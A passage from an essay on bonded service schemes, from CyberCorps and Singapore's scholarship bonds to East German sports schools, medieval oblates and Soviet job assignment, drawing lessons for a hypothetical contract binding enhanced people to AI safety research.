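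These terms assume that the government will want to hire the people it has trained. There was some doubt about this even before 2025, and CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, has urged the government to make hiring more certain for CyberCorps graduates and do more to retain them. From February 2025, as the new administration cut the federal workforce, agencies including NASA and the Department of Health and Human Services withdrew job offers to CyberCorps students, Defense One (2025) reported. Other agencies had stopped hiring. Many participants told CyberScoop, which covers cybersecurity policy, that they regretted signing up.

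In every other scheme so far, the sponsor's problem was that people might not want to serve. The CyberCorps graduates wanted to serve, but the government had closed off the jobs and could still bill them for not having one. The leaving condition doesn't describe their position, because they would owe P without gaining g.

Officials recognised the problem. During the federal shutdown in autumn 2025, an OPM spokesperson told CyberScoop that the agency would work on a "mass deferment" after the shutdown to give graduates more time. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, OPM had not yet moved anyone into repayment. The agency also reminded graduates that some state, local and tribal government posts count as service. Both measures help, but a deferment only postpones the debt. Someone who graduated in May 2025 would have reached the original deadline in November 2026.

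Hiring remained unreliable in 2026. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which seems the natural employer for these students, had advertised internships for CyberCorps scholars starting that May, but cancelled them in April because of funding problems at its parent department. CyberMaterial notes that this was the second year in a row that some applicants had lost a placement. The scholarship requires an internship, so the cancellation kept students from meeting their obligations while they were still studying.

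CyberCorps also defines service by time in a qualifying post. A graduate who spends two years on routine paperwork satisfies the bond, as does one who finds serious flaws in government systems. A high placement rate would therefore mean that agencies had filled their vacancies, which is useful when they are short of staff, but it would be little evidence of how good the work was.

A bond for safety research would be at least as exposed to a shortage of jobs as the CyberCorps bond is. CyberCorps graduates could work for hundreds of agencies, but a single policy change closed many of those agencies to them at once. AI safety has far fewer employers, and several may depend on the same funders. A CyberCorps student usually starts work within a few years of signing, but a sponsor that paid to enhance an embryo would have to wait about two decades to offer that person a job. By then the sponsor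 might have closed, or the field might need different skills.

The contract could at least put this risk on the sponsor by cancelling the debt if the sponsor did not offer a suitable post within a fixed time. The sponsor would then have a reason to set aside money for salaries before paying for anyone's training or enhancement.

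## What became of children committed to a career by parents or the state?

Korea's future scientists make their pledge at about fifteen, but East German and Chinese officials often picked future athletes in primary school, and medieval parents gave small children to monasteries for life. Adults decided what these younger children would become, so their situation is closer than any cadet's or medical student's to that of someone enhanced before birth.

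### East Germany's sports schools

In 1954 the Politburo, which led East Germany's ruling party, called for elite sports clubs and special sports schools for children. The government used international victories to present socialism as superior, according to the DDR Museum's *The path to professional sport in the GDR*. It later concentrated its money on the sports that promised the most medals. In a report on sport in the state of Brandenburg, Braun (2013) treats the separation of these sports from the rest and the scouting of children as the basic decisions that structured the system.

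From the early 1970s, teachers and coaches measured almost every young schoolchild in the country, recorded how well they ran, jumped and threw, and looked for the build that suited each sport. They invited the most promising to train several times a week at a local centre. The best of these moved to a sports school, usually as boarders, and trained with the elite club attached to it. Gymnasts might arrive before they were ten and rowers in their teens.

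Few pupils at East Germany's sports schools reached the Olympics. By the late 1980s about 25 schools had roughly 10,000 pupils. If pupils stayed six years on average, about 6,700 left in each four-year Olympic cycle. East Germany sent a little over 300 athletes to the Winter and Summer Games of 1988, so at a rough estimate no more than one pupil in twenty made an Olympic team.

Coaches tested pupils regularly and sent those who missed their targets back to ordinary schools. Those pupils owed the state nothing, but they had given years of childhood to a sport they would no longer pursue seriously. Officials lost little when they chose wrongly, so they could start with far more children than they needed.

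Officials also drugged the athletes. From 1974 they organised the doping centrally under a secret programme called State Plan Theme 14.25, and doctors and coaches gave steroids to an estimated 10,000 athletes. Some were girls in their early teens. Coaches often told them the pills were vitamins, and their parents generally didn't know about the doping. The drugs permanently deepened some girls' voices, and many former athletes have since reported serious illnesses.

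In 2000 a Berlin court convicted Manfred Ewald, the former head of East German sport, and Manfred Höppner, a senior sports doctor, of being accessories to bodily harm. Both received suspended sentences. A German law in 2002 created a €2 million compensation fund, which paid about €10,400 each to 194 people. A second law in 2016 offered further victims €10,500 each. These payments were for damage to health and were small for injuries that could last a lifetime.

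Doping is the part of East Germany's treatment of young athletes that most resembles enhancement, because officials altered children's bodies to serve the state. Parents who choose an embryo for the child's own good are doing something very different. But a state that enhanced children to produce researchers would, like East Germany, have a reason to play down side effects.

Some East German officials were uneasy at the time. *Der Ausbau der Kinder- und Jugendsportschulen (KJS) der DDR* (Hoffmann, 2003) examines a conflict between the education ministry and the national sports federation over whether elite sport for children should be more humane. The doping still continued until the state collapsed.

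East Germany, with about 17 million people, won 20 gold medals at the 1972 Summer Olympics and 40 in 1976. Nobody can tell from the medals how much its sports schools contributed, because the same athletes had also been scouted, coached and often doped. Germany now has elite sports schools that families choose. Among German athletes at the 2004 Summer Olympics, those who had attended one did no better than those who hadn't, though the two groups' results differed at the 2006 Winter Games. These comparisons leave out everyone who failed to make the team, so the schools may still help more children reach the Olympics.

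### China's sports schools

China built its sports schools on the Soviet model and still runs them. The most successful pupils join provincial teams and then national ones. Under the traditional system, the state paid for all their training and gave them an income and housing, according to CGTN's *China's sports system wrestles with commercialization*. Neither China nor East Germany needed a fixed-term contract to keep its athletes, because the state controlled the teams, the coaches and entry to international competitions, so an athlete who left could not pursue the sport elsewhere.

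The schools have become less popular as China has grown richer. There were 3,687 in 1990 and fewer by 2016, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. Reuters' *Training China's Olympic future* reported that the number of table tennis athletes in training had fallen by almost a quarter since 1987, to 23,266.

Supporters can fairly say that the schools gave poor children a chance to rise. Huang, who spoke for one of them, recalled that the schools were extremely attractive in the 1980s and 1990s, when families were poorer and valued the generous subsidies more. A child from such a family might otherwise have had little schooling, and a place on a provincial team came with a wage and housing.

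How good the chance was depends on what happened to the athletes who never became famous. China Labour Bulletin's *After the dream has faded* reports that China had about 50,000 registered professional athletes, of whom some 3,000 retired each year, and that only about a third of those retiring were placed in a proper job. It also cites a survey, reported in a local newspaper, that put unemployment among retired athletes at 40%. Other estimates are much lower. In weightlifting, wrestling and boxing, for example, short-term unemployment after retirement has reached about 15%.

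Missed schooling was the main cause of retired athletes' trouble. Zhang Shangwu joined the national gymnastics team at 12, gave up middle school, and won a title at the 2001 World University Games. A decade later he was begging at a Beijing subway station. Most retired athletes fared better, but they typically left sport in their twenties with few qualifications and few skills that other employers wanted.

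Huang told Stabroek News' *China rethinks its sporting obsession as Rio Olympics approach* (2016) that parents were now less willing to send the schools a child who did fairly well in exams. This weakens the defence of the schools a little. Families accepted the terms when they had few alternatives and began to refuse them when they had better ones, so their earlier willingness is poor evidence that the terms were good.

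The Chinese government has tried to repair the damage. From about 2000 it let retired athletes enter university without taking the entrance exams, according to the online magazine Wainao (2024). But Reuters reported that a later official inspection found some sports schools still spent too little on education. The Aspen Institute's profile of Chinese sport (2023) noted that young athletes also had no formal system for reporting abuse.

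A sponsor that teaches a child only one skill can keep the adult without charging a penalty for leaving, because someone with a poor education has less to gain by going elsewhere. A sponsor of research would defeat its own purpose by doing this, because good researchers need a broad education, which also lets them find other work.

### Li Na and the right to fly alone

Li Na, China's most successful tennis player, first trained in badminton and took up tennis at about nine. She later wrote that the adults had agreed on the change without asking her. At the end of 2002, aged 20, she quit the national team after poor health and friction with its management, and went to study journalism at a university in Wuhan. Two years later Sun Jinfang, a former volleyball champion who had recently taken charge of Chinese tennis, persuaded her to return. That year Li became the first Chinese player to win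 a singles title on the women's professional tour, according to WTA's *Na Li*.

Li continued to criticise the system while she was still in it. Beijing Review (2014) reported that after a defeat in 2005 she blamed the national team's "defective system" and said that rewards should depend on results. In December 2008 Li, Zheng Jie, Peng Shuai and Yan Zi left the national team under an experiment that became known as "fly alone".

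The four players could now choose their coaches and tournaments. They had previously given up as much as 65% of their prize money, according to Reuters' *Zheng leaves CTA* (2008). *We do not claim a cent of Li or Zheng's prizemoney* (Yu, 2010) reports that under the new contract they owed the Chinese Tennis Association 8% of their winnings on the women's tour and 12% in some other cases. Zheng told a newspaper that she finally controlled her own time. She could miss the winter training camp for the first time and take a holiday with her parents.

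In return they lost their security. The association had covered their travel and other costs, a tennis official explained to the New Zealand broadcaster RNZ, and they now had to pay for these themselves. A player who had kept 35% of her winnings and now kept 92% was better off only if

0.57 × W > C

where W is her yearly prize money and C is what she spends on coaching, travel and other costs that the state used to pay. If those costs came to 200,000 a year, she would need to win more than about 350,000. The new terms therefore suited established stars and would have ruined most beginners. For Li they were worth a great deal. Of the €1.2 million she won at the 2011 French Open, she would have owed up to €780,000 under the old terms. At 8% she owed €96,000.

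That victory made her the first Asian player to win a Grand Slam singles title, and she won the Australian Open in 2014. Time's *Li Na* (2013) credits her with standing up to the system and persuading the association to change its policy. China Sports Insider's *Li Na provides perfect retort to former boss* (2014) calls the story of a lone rebel too simple, because the players pushed for the reform but Sun and her colleagues allowed it. Sun later said the officials had taken many risks. Both accounts can be true. Li had already shown she was willing to leave tennis altogether, so officials had good reason to think they might lose her if they refused.

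Li's titles don't prove that freedom made her a better player. She was already one of the country's four best players when she left, and Zheng reached the Wimbledon semi-final in July 2008 while still in the state system. But the reform didn't prevent success, as both women reached the Australian Open semi-finals in 2010.

China Daily (2011) reported that officials complained Li undervalued what the state had done for her. The complaint had some merit, since the state had paid for years of her training. The 8% share partly addressed it, because Sun said the association spent the money on young players. A sponsor of enhancement could also ask for a small share of future earnings instead of years of service. The highest earners would repay the most, but the sponsor would receive money rather than research.

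### Children given to monasteries

From late antiquity to the later Middle Ages, Christian parents could give a child to a monastery in a ceremony called oblation, or offering. *Les enfants dans les monastères du Moyen Âge* (Neiske, 2001) describes the procedure set out in the Rule of St Benedict, a sixth-century guide to monastic life. The parents wrote the monastic promise on the child's behalf, then wrapped the document and the child's hand in the altar cloth, together with the bread and wine for the mass. They also swore never to give the child any property, directly or through anyone else, because Benedict wanted the child to have no hope of an inheritance.

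A child given to a monastery by his parents became a monk at once, whereas an adult had to spend months on probation, hear the Rule read aloud several times, and convince the older monks that he meant it. Guenther (2006), in *Defining and Shaping the Moral Self in the Ninth Century*, points out that only the parents' intention counted in the children's ceremony. In a few contracts from the French monastery of Sauxillanges, families added a kind of guarantor. This was a brother, a nephew or even the father, who had to take the boy's place if he died before becoming a monk.

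Many parents who gave children as oblates wanted a spiritual reward or close ties with a powerful monastery, but monks at Cluny complained that families sent them children who were disabled or otherwise hard to provide for. *In Samuel's image*, by the historian Mayke de Jong, argues that oblation was a sacrifice, modelled on the biblical Hannah, who gave her son Samuel to the Temple, and not mainly a respectable way to abandon unwanted children.

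Early church leaders disagreed about whether the child could later refuse. In the fourth century Basil of Caesarea, a bishop in what is now Turkey, wanted monks to question oblates closely at sixteen or seventeen before they took a final vow (Doran 1990, *Oblation or Obligation?*). But in 633 the bishops of Spain ruled at the Fourth Council of Toledo that a father's devotion and a person's own profession were equally binding ways to become a monk, and that neither kind of monk could return to the world. Lawyers were still dealing with this rule five centuries later, because the council's canons strongly influenced Gratian's *Decretum*, the standard collection of church law from about 1140 (Szuromi 2006).

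### Gottschalk's appeal

Gottschalk, the son of a Saxon count, was born around 804 and entered the German monastery of Fulda as a small boy. In 829 he told a council of bishops at Mainz that his abbot, Hrabanus Maurus, had forced him to become a monk. He also argued that the witnesses to his oblation, the ceremony in which a child was given to a monastery, had not been Saxons, although Saxon law required Saxon witnesses. The bishops agreed that his vows had been forced and were invalid.

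Hrabanus appealed to the emperor, Louis the Pious, and wrote a treatise on the oblation of boys. He cited the Old Testament and early Christian authorities to argue that a parent's vow was binding and that the child could not cancel it later. He said little about what the child wanted. According to Reading Religion's *Heresy and Dissent in the Carolingian Empire*, he also condemned the bishops' verdict as heresy in the treatise.

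Historians disagree about the final result of Gottschalk's appeal. Guenther, like the older account on the Catholic website New Advent, says that he could leave Fulda but had to remain a monk, and moved to the monastery of Orbais in France. Others think that he won his freedom and later returned to monastic life by choice.

The two men met again in 848, when Hrabanus, by then archbishop of Mainz, oversaw Gottschalk's conviction for heresy. Gottschalk had taught that God decided in advance who would be saved and who would be damned, so the charge was not directly about oblation. A year later a second council had him beaten and forced him to burn his writings, and he spent the rest of his life as a prisoner, according to Reviews in History's *Heresy and Dissent in the Carolingian Empire*. Gottschalk was quarrelsome and might have made enemies anywhere, but his case shows the danger of challenging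 a sponsor that also controls the courts.

### How the church came to let children choose

Church law took another four centuries to give oblates a secure right to leave. Guenther and Neiske describe the main steps.

| Date | Ruling | What it meant for the child |
|---|---|---|
| 817 | Council of Aachen | Had to confirm the parents' promise on reaching the age of reason, but could not clearly refuse |
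| 868 | Council of Worms | The parents' vow counted as the child's own |
| 895 | Council of Tribur | Could leave at twelve |
| 1234 | Decretals of Pope Gregory IX | Free to choose on reaching maturity |
| 1430 | Pope Martin V | Parents could not give a child under fourteen |

Neiske, drawing on the historian Nora Berend, attributes the change partly to a new comparison. Earlier writers had likened oblation to baptism, which a baby receives without consenting, but later lawyers compared it to marriage, which requires the free consent of both partners. Orlandis likewise sees the Decretals as the end of a long period of uncertainty, although Doran thinks they left much about the oblate's status unclear.

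Some monasteries had already stopped relying on children. The Cistercians, a strict new order, set a minimum age of 15 in 1134 and raised it to 18 in 1157, though individual houses often broke the rule. The order grew greatly in the same period, so a religious institution could evidently find enough committed adults without binding children.

Defenders of oblation could point to its successes, as defenders of the sports schools do. Bede, Thomas Aquinas and Hrabanus himself all entered monasteries as children. Hermann of Reichenau, who was severely disabled, arrived at seven and became a distinguished chronicler, mathematician and writer on music. A monk at Cluny in the late eleventh century thought a king's son could hardly receive more careful attention in his father's palace than the least of the boys at Cluny. But unhappy monks who never learned to write well left few records. Even Orderic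 Vitalis, who became a celebrated historian, remembered in old age that he and his father had both wept when his father gave him away.

### How enhancement before birth would differ

Sports schools and monasteries made it harder for a child to take up any other career, but an enhanced child would grow up with more choices than other people. If a sponsor stopped paying for their education, or their family disinherited them, they could probably still earn a good living. So parents and sponsors would have much less hold over them than an abbot had over an oblate with no inheritance.

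Coaches also chose children who had already shown some ability, then dismissed those who did not improve. Whoever selects or edits an embryo knows nothing about the child's interests and can't dismiss the child later. A sponsor who expected one in twenty enhanced children to become a good safety researcher would have to regard the enhancement of the other nineteen as a gift. That would be easy to accept if the parents had wanted enhancement for the child's sake, but much harder if the sponsor had paid only to get researchers.

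The church eventually let oblates choose at maturity whether to stay. This policy would suit enhanced people better, because they could start another career at once if they declined safety work, while a boy who left a monastery at fourteen might have no property and no trade. It would also respect what philosophers call a child's right to an open future, and modern law seldom holds people to promises made for them as minors.

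AI safety research also differs from competitive swimming and monastic life because nobody can write down in advance the discovery that would make advanced AI safe, or the exercises that would lead a child to it. An East German coach knew what time a swimmer had to beat and had a training plan for getting there. An abbot knew which prayers a monk should say and could see whether he came to say them. Both could correct a child's mistakes every day, and a reluctant child could still win the race or attend the service.

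## How have bonded people resisted, and how have sponsors responded?

Gottschalk had to ask a council of bishops to free him from his parents' promise, but most bonded adults can pay to leave. Those who can't afford it may stay and complain, fail to turn up for work, or go abroad. Sponsors have responded by publicising cases, withholding diplomas, banning people from returning home and leaving relatives with debts.

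### Singapore's bond-breakers

For decades Singapore has sent some of its best school-leavers to foreign universities in return for years of work in the public sector. Lee Hsien Loong, then deputy prime minister, told Parliament in 1998 that an overseas scholarship cost about S$250,000 (Lee 1998, *Ministerial Statement on Scholars and Scholarship Bonds*). Scholars who left early owed liquidated damages, a sum fixed in the contract. A Singaporean blog, Next Stop Wonderland (2008), describes the usual bill as the cost of the scholarship plus interest at a rate above the banks' prime rate.

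By then more scholars were choosing to pay damages instead of serving. Lee said that they now received many other job offers and that quite a few families could easily afford to pay. In August 1997 the Economic Development Board (EDB), which ran several of the scholarships, announced tighter terms and warned that it would publish the names of people who broke their bonds. Early in 1998 the EDB and the National Computer Board (NCB) named three students who were still at university and did not intend to serve at all.

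One of them, Hector Yee, was studying computer science at Cornell University. Eight days after the NCB agreed to let him stay for a fifth year to take a master's degree, he wrote to say he was breaking his bond. He later explained that depriving the world of his research in computer graphics would be "a great evil".

The naming started an argument about what a scholar has promised. Chng Hee Kok, a member of parliament, told the EDB's chairman, Philip Yeo, that scholars who paid the damages had met their obligations. Yeo replied that members who held such views should resign. Lee said in Parliament that Yeo had been wrong to say this, but defended the decision to name the students. Lee had approved the press statement himself.

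Lee argued that a scholarship is a moral promise as well as a contract. No applicant tells the interviewers that he will leave as soon as something better turns up, and each explains why he should have the place instead of someone else. A scholar who leaves has therefore taken the place of another student who might have served. One of Lee's ministers compared the sponsor to a builder who has ordered bricks. The builder needs the bricks, not compensation, and would be furious if the supplier sold them to someone else for a few cents more.

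Lee also conceded that no court can make an unwilling person work, that much can change in the ten years or more between the award and the end of the bond, and that several members of parliament had bought out their own bonds. sg-comment's *Bond-breakers* (2004), another blog post, asks why a scholarship should then differ from any other contract. It argues that breaking a commercial contract also harms someone, and that damages are the remedy both parties agreed to. It adds that a scholar may have a good reason to change his mind once he knows more about the work.

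Lee's argument works well against someone who planned from the start to take the degree and pay, because that person misled the interviewers and paying doesn't undo that. It works less well against someone who meant to serve at eighteen but wanted something else at twenty-two, because the contract provided for that change and set a price for leaving. A sponsor who regards payment as a last resort, not an option, should at least tell candidates so before they sign.

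Publishing names is harder to defend. Lee argued that a scholar who had done nothing wrong had no reason to object to publicity, but people often have good reasons that they would prefer to keep private. He also cited the American government's list of 1,402 health professionals who had defaulted on their student loans, but those people still owed the money. In May 1999, by contrast, the National Computer Board (1999) named another scholar in a press release that also confirmed he had paid the damages.

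That scholar left a year after the first three names appeared, so the threat did not stop him. By 2004 the EDB and the agency that had replaced the NCB had stopped naming people. An EDB spokesman said that it had already sent a strong signal and that the number leaving early was negligible. The EDB had tightened its terms in the same period, and it published no figures that would separate the effect of naming from that of the new terms. Yee was working at Google by 2008, and Yeo told a reporter that he was glad Yee was not in Singapore. Yeo argued more persuasively that letting one scholar in a hundred stay abroad would make a mockery of the 99 who came home.

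### How many scholars leave

Few of Singapore's government scholars break their bonds. Ministries and other public bodies awarded about 450 scholarships a year between 2014 and 2023, according to *Termination of scholarship bonds by Government scholarship recipients* (2025), a parliamentary reply from the Public Service Division. In an average year, 10 scholars broke their bonds while studying and 14 resigned before finishing their service. If the number of awards was fairly steady, about 5% of scholars left early, whereas 27% of American medical scholars repaid their money instead of serving.

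An earlier reply, *STEM scholarships statistics* (2016), covers a group more like future AI safety researchers. Three public bodies, including the science agency A*STAR, sent 511 undergraduates abroad between 2007 and 2012 to study science, technology, engineering or mathematics. By March 2016, 24 of them (4.7%) had left before completing their bonds. Others were still studying or serving, so the final share was probably higher.

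These totals don't show whether the people who left were the most able. An anonymous government scholar who commented on Mr Wang's *Scholarship System Blues* (2006) thought they were. The commenter reasoned that on a S$300,000 scholarship with a six-year bond, the debt falls by S$50,000 for each year served. After four or five years, someone on a fast-track salary can afford to pay the rest, and those wanted by investment banks will do so. One comment is weak evidence, but the leaving condition gives the same result when the penalty shrinks with service.

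### A scientist who stayed and protested

In 2003, when she was about 19, Eng Kai Er accepted an A*STAR scholarship. It paid for a degree at Cambridge and a doctorate in infection biology at the Karolinska Institute in Sweden, and in return she owed six years of research. By November 2014 she had served two. She announced on a website that she was not interested in science at all, and that leaving at the end of September would have cost her S$741,657.37 (Davie, 2014, _A*Star scientist took up two scholarships_). In protest she set up the No Star Arts Grant, which gave S$1,000 a month of her salary to arts projects unlikely to find other funding.

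With four years left, leaving would have cost Eng about S$185,000 for each remaining year. Few people would pay that much to change careers, and fewer could raise the money at 30. The penalty therefore kept Eng at A*STAR, as A*STAR had designed it to, even though Eng did not want to be a scientist.

A*STAR replied that scholarships carry a moral responsibility and that it had to account to the public for the money. It let returning scholars move into related work, such as research administration, after two years in a laboratory. Eng had reportedly asked, without success, to serve the rest of her bond at the National Arts Council. A*STAR also said that she had taken a second scholarship for the doctorate and could have refused it. But Eng told Malay Mail (2015) that she had joined a single programme and had promised at the outset to take both degrees.

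Most of the public sided with A*STAR. Newspaper readers called Eng ungrateful, and one former scholar suggested that A*STAR end her bond, collect the damages and spend them on someone more deserving. An anonymous bonded scholar was more sympathetic, asking what anyone knows at eighteen. Eng said she objected to bonded scholarships in general, not to A*STAR, and she did not accuse the agency of ruining her life. By the time the grant was ready, she was happy enough to wonder whether to launch it.

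A research sponsor should worry more about her account of the doctorate than about her protest. She said she had to claim an interest in science to get a place, felt guilty about it, and confessed to her supervisors only after police arrested her in 2009 for walking naked through a Singapore nightlife district. She believes she did her best and did not let them down. But a bond gives people in her position a reason to hide their loss of interest, and a sponsor may keep assigning them important problems for years.

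In 2017 she told the arts website Bakchormeeboy, in its *Artist Spotlight*, that she was not a scientist, never would be, and was just waiting for the bond to be over. No supervisor's assessment of her research in those years has become public, so we don't know how much A*STAR gained by keeping her.

### Soviet graduates who never arrived

From the early 1930s the Soviet state assigned graduates to jobs instead of charging them for their education. *The National Politics of Labor Policy* (Grossman 1977) describes the system in the 1970s. Planners in Moscow approved the number of graduates for each industry and region, and a commission at each college matched individuals to posts. The college's director chaired the commission, which included an official from the relevant ministry and representatives of the Communist Party and its youth league, the Komsomol. Graduates of full-time courses,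 nearly 1.2 million in 1975, had to stay in their posts for three years.

Graduates could not buy their way out of this system. The state tried to keep them from taking other jobs by forbidding managers to hire anyone in those three years who lacked the right papers. But the commissions could let certain graduates find their own work, including disabled people, pregnant women, and the spouses of army officers or of graduates already serving. About 15% of graduates got this permission in 1975.

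Some students married to avoid being sent away. Gateway to Russia's *How Soviet people got a job* quotes an indignant Komsomol official in Leningrad, who mocked students as willing to marry the monument to Peter the Great if it let them stay. Others ignored the order, and archives in Siberia record how many did so at particular colleges and how many left their assigned jobs early.

| Group | What happened |
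|---|---|
| Tomsk teacher-training graduates assigned to schools in the region, 1959–60 | 36 of 189 (19%) did not arrive |
| Young engineers sent to the Tomsk timber combine, 1959 | 157 of 302 (52%) left within a year |
| Kemerovo University economics graduates, about 1981 | 22 of 46 (48%) did not arrive |
| Kemerovo University mathematics graduates, about 1981 | 6 of 108 (6%) did not arrive without good reason |
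| Young teachers sent to the Altai region, early 1980s | Up to 1,500 a year left, while just over 2,000 a year arrived |

These cases are not a fair sample, because officials and journalists wrote most about the places with the worst trouble. Still, they include losses much higher than Singapore's, under a state with far more control over where people worked and lived. Kemerovo's economists and mathematicians attended the same university under the same rules, so the threat of punishment can't explain the gap between them. The economists may have had better jobs to go to.

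Employers helped people escape their assignments. One Kemerovo biologist assigned to a mining town instead took a job at a forensic laboratory in the regional capital, although the rules forbade managers to hire her. A history graduate told a newspaper that he would not go to a village school because the pay was low.

In May 1963 the Soviet government ordered colleges to withhold diplomas until graduates had worked for a year, and to issue temporary certificates in the meantime. The rule did not change the number of graduates who failed to arrive at their assigned jobs, and the government dropped it in September 1966. In 1981 Kemerovo University responded to the problem with more careers guidance and more lectures on duty to society.

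Poor living conditions explain many of the early departures. The engineers at the timber combine left because of them, and in the Altai region about 900 teachers were lodging in private homes in 1983–84. Officials in Tyumen had tried to solve the problem by building 308 flats for young teachers and doctors in 1960 and 1961, but these were too few.

Employers also could not dismiss an assigned graduate without permission from a ministry, so wrong assignments tended to last the full three years. In 1972 the government added a probationary year, when employers could find out what a graduate was good at.

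Some Russians remember the guarantee of a job fondly. Petrova and Sitnikova (2025) asked people of different generations about job assignment, and respondents saw help with a first contract as a benefit. But they also wanted flexible hours and expected to change jobs often, which planned assignments can hardly allow.

### Assignment in Belarus today

Belarus kept the Soviet system of assigning graduates to jobs. According to a critical policy report, *They don't ask you. They assign you* (2026), the state assigned 98,000 graduates of universities, colleges and vocational schools in 2024, about three-quarters of them to jobs in the state sector. Anyone who studied full-time at public expense must work for one to five years wherever a commission sends them. They learn their options only a month before the commission decides.

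The state media defend the system as a protection for the young. *Белорусская система распределения* (Азанович, 2026), an article in the main state newspaper, calls it a mechanism of stability in turbulent times. About 60,000 young specialists were due to start work in August 2026, according to the same journalist's guide to the rules, *Распределение от а до я* (2026).

A graduate who refuses a post owes compensation of six to twelve months' salary. For a two-year assignment, that is three to six months' salary for each year of service, so a job elsewhere that pays 50% more would always cover it. But the state does not publish a clear formula, so graduates don't know the sum until they refuse. This uncertainty probably deters some people who would gain by leaving, and the lack of a clear formula lets officials charge some graduates more than others.

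In the Brest region, a border region that may not be typical, 42.5% of graduates did not keep their first assigned job. The report also describes sham marriages and fake jobs, much like the Soviet ones, and names the threat of assignment as one reason young people go abroad to study. It opposes the system, which it considers forced labour under international conventions, but does not demand immediate abolition. It proposes a fixed public formula for the compensation, an appeals body independent of the universities, payment over five to ten years, and a right to change employer because of illness, family circumstances or the employer's misconduct. Any of these would also improve a private sponsor's contract.

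### Leaving the country

A debt is hard to collect from someone abroad. Singapore subsidises foreign students' university fees in return for three years' work, and about 4% of them defaulted in the decade to 2022, according to *Bond fulfilment of tuition grant holders & scholars* (2022), a reply by Singapore's Ministry of Education. The ministry excused only people who had died or had very serious illnesses. Defaulters had received about S$5.5 million a year in grants, and the government had recovered money from only a few of them, according to an earlier reply (Singapore's Ministry of Education, 2019). A minister told Parliament that the government would also act to stop people who did not pay from working, in an exchange that the Leader of the Opposition's office published as *International Students Receiving Tuition Grants and Their Employment Status After Graduation* (2024). That threat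 means little to someone who already has a job in another country. In *Scholarship Bonds 2005*, Singapore's Ministry of Health also reported a loss of S$1.5 million, mainly because nurses it had recruited in China absconded.

Cuba uses a much harsher penalty. Health workers who abandon a mission abroad generally can't return to Cuba for eight years, which separates them from their families, and the criminal code also allows prison sentences. Cuba has sent doctors and nurses abroad since 1963, and host governments pay the Cuban state for many of them. Brazil employed thousands of Cuban doctors from 2013, but they received only about a quarter of what it paid for their work.

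In 2019 two United Nations human rights experts wrote to Cuba that conditions reported on its medical missions, including low pay, surveillance and restrictions on movement, could amount to forced labour. Cuba denies this, saying that doctors volunteer and keep their home salaries while they are away, and that the missions' income pays for free health care and medical training in Cuba. It also accuses the United States of attacking the missions to cut off that income. The American government does have a political motive, but that doesn't disprove former participants' accounts, and a doctor who volunteers to go can still be unable to leave freely afterwards.

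The ban on returning did not stop people from leaving when another country made it easy. Between 2006 and 2017 the United States ran a special entry programme for Cuban health workers on missions in third countries and approved more than 7,000 applications. When Brazil's president-elect demanded in 2018 that Cuban doctors there receive their full pay and be free to bring their families, Cuba recalled more than 8,000 of them. About 2,000 stayed in Brazil. The recall left many poor and remote districts without a doctor.

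### Debts for relatives

The China Scholarship Council, a state body that funds study abroad, requires scholars to return and work in China for two years. Those who don't must repay the money plus a 30% penalty, and guarantors in China, often relatives, are liable if the scholar doesn't pay. Reporting in Germany and Sweden in 2023 drew attention to these contracts, some of which also restricted the guarantors' foreign travel and required loyalty to the state. Several Swedish universities then ended or suspended their agreements with the council. Guarantors gave scholars more to lose by defaulting, but requiring them also left the council with fewer university places for later students.

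Singapore uses guarantors too. At Nanyang Technological University, scholars and their guarantors are each liable for the whole sum, with interest at 10% compounded yearly, according to NTU's *Non-Fulfilment of Bond Obligations*. At that rate, a debt of S$100,000 would grow to about S$195,000 in seven years. The sponsor puts pressure on the scholar by threatening someone who neither received the education nor decided to leave. Poor families may also have nobody with enough savings to sign.

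Indonesians have argued about whether scholars need to return at all. The country's education endowment fund, LPDP, pays for postgraduate study and has usually required recipients to work in Indonesia for about twice as long as they studied. In early 2023 LPDP disclosed that 413 of some 35,500 recipients had not come back as required. That was about 1%, though many of the others were still studying, and it angered the public because taxpayers had funded them. In late 2024 the minister for higher education suggested that scholars need not hurry home while Indonesia had so few suitable research posts. Critics objected that the country would lose the people it had paid to train. Both positions have merit, because forcing specialists to return to unrelated work wastes their training, while waiving the duty turns a bonded scholarship into a gift.

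### Teachers billed by mistake

Sponsors also break their side of a bond, sometimes through poor administration. The American TEACH Grant gives trainee teachers up to $4,000 a year if they agree to teach a subject with a shortage of teachers, in a school serving poor families, for four of the eight years after they finish their course. If they don't, the grant becomes a loan, with interest charged from the day they first received the money.

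Teachers also had to send in a form every year to certify their service or their intention to serve. A missing signature or a form that arrived a few days late could turn the whole grant into a loan, and for years the Education Department treated this as irreversible. In 2015 federal auditors found that a loan company working for the department had converted more than 2,000 people's grants in error. A 2018 study for the department found that 63% of early recipients had had their grants converted to loans. Many of them had left teaching or had never taught in an eligible school, but about a third of them had met the service requirement or expected to.

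The broadcaster NPR publicised these cases in 2018, and at the end of that year the department agreed to review them. By mid-2021 it had restored grants worth over $44 million to more than 6,500 teachers. It also changed the rules so that a late form alone no longer triggers the conversion. But some teachers had already spent years paying debts they did not owe, and a few had left the profession because of them. Like some CyberCorps graduates, these teachers were penalised for something other than refusing to serve.

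A sponsor has little reason to prevent such mistakes if each one brings in money. Later Russian rules on targeted training, in which a student signs with a particular employer, were meant to correct this by making the employer liable too. A graduate who refused the job had to repay the cost of the support and pay a fine of twice that amount, while an employer who failed to provide the job owed the graduate twice the cost.

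A research sponsor may also lose interest in a field. In 2026 a Singaporean member of parliament asked how many A*STAR scholars had seen their research areas lose priority while they were still bonded. The minister gave no number, but said that about 80% of scholarship graduates worked in roles that used their doctoral expertise and that A*STAR arranged transfers to universities or companies where necessary (Singapore Ministry of Trade and Industry, *Written reply to PQ on A*STAR scholarship recipients’ research fields*, 2026).

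### Sponsors that backed down

Some sponsors decided that bonding school-leavers was not worthwhile. In 2006 the port operator PSA, which had awarded about 20 scholarships a year, awarded none. DBS, a large Singaporean bank, stopped funding school-leavers and began funding final-year undergraduates and postgraduates instead, probably without a bond, according to a Sunday Times report that Mr Wang reproduces. Recruitment experts suspected that bond-breaking was one cause, though neither company gave it as a reason. Another possible cause was that some scholars were unsuited to the jobs. DBS's new approach let it choose people whose abilities and interests were already clearer, which is also the advantage of loan repayment for doctors.

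Harsher penalties achieved less than sponsors had hoped. After three years, the Soviet government stopped withholding diplomas because graduates still did not arrive, and Singapore's agencies stopped publishing names without showing that this had retained anyone. Heavy debts and bans on returning home probably held some people, including Eng. But she used part of her salary to campaign against the bond, and the Cuban doctors who left could not go home even if they later wanted to.

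## What kinds of service obligation does the law allow?

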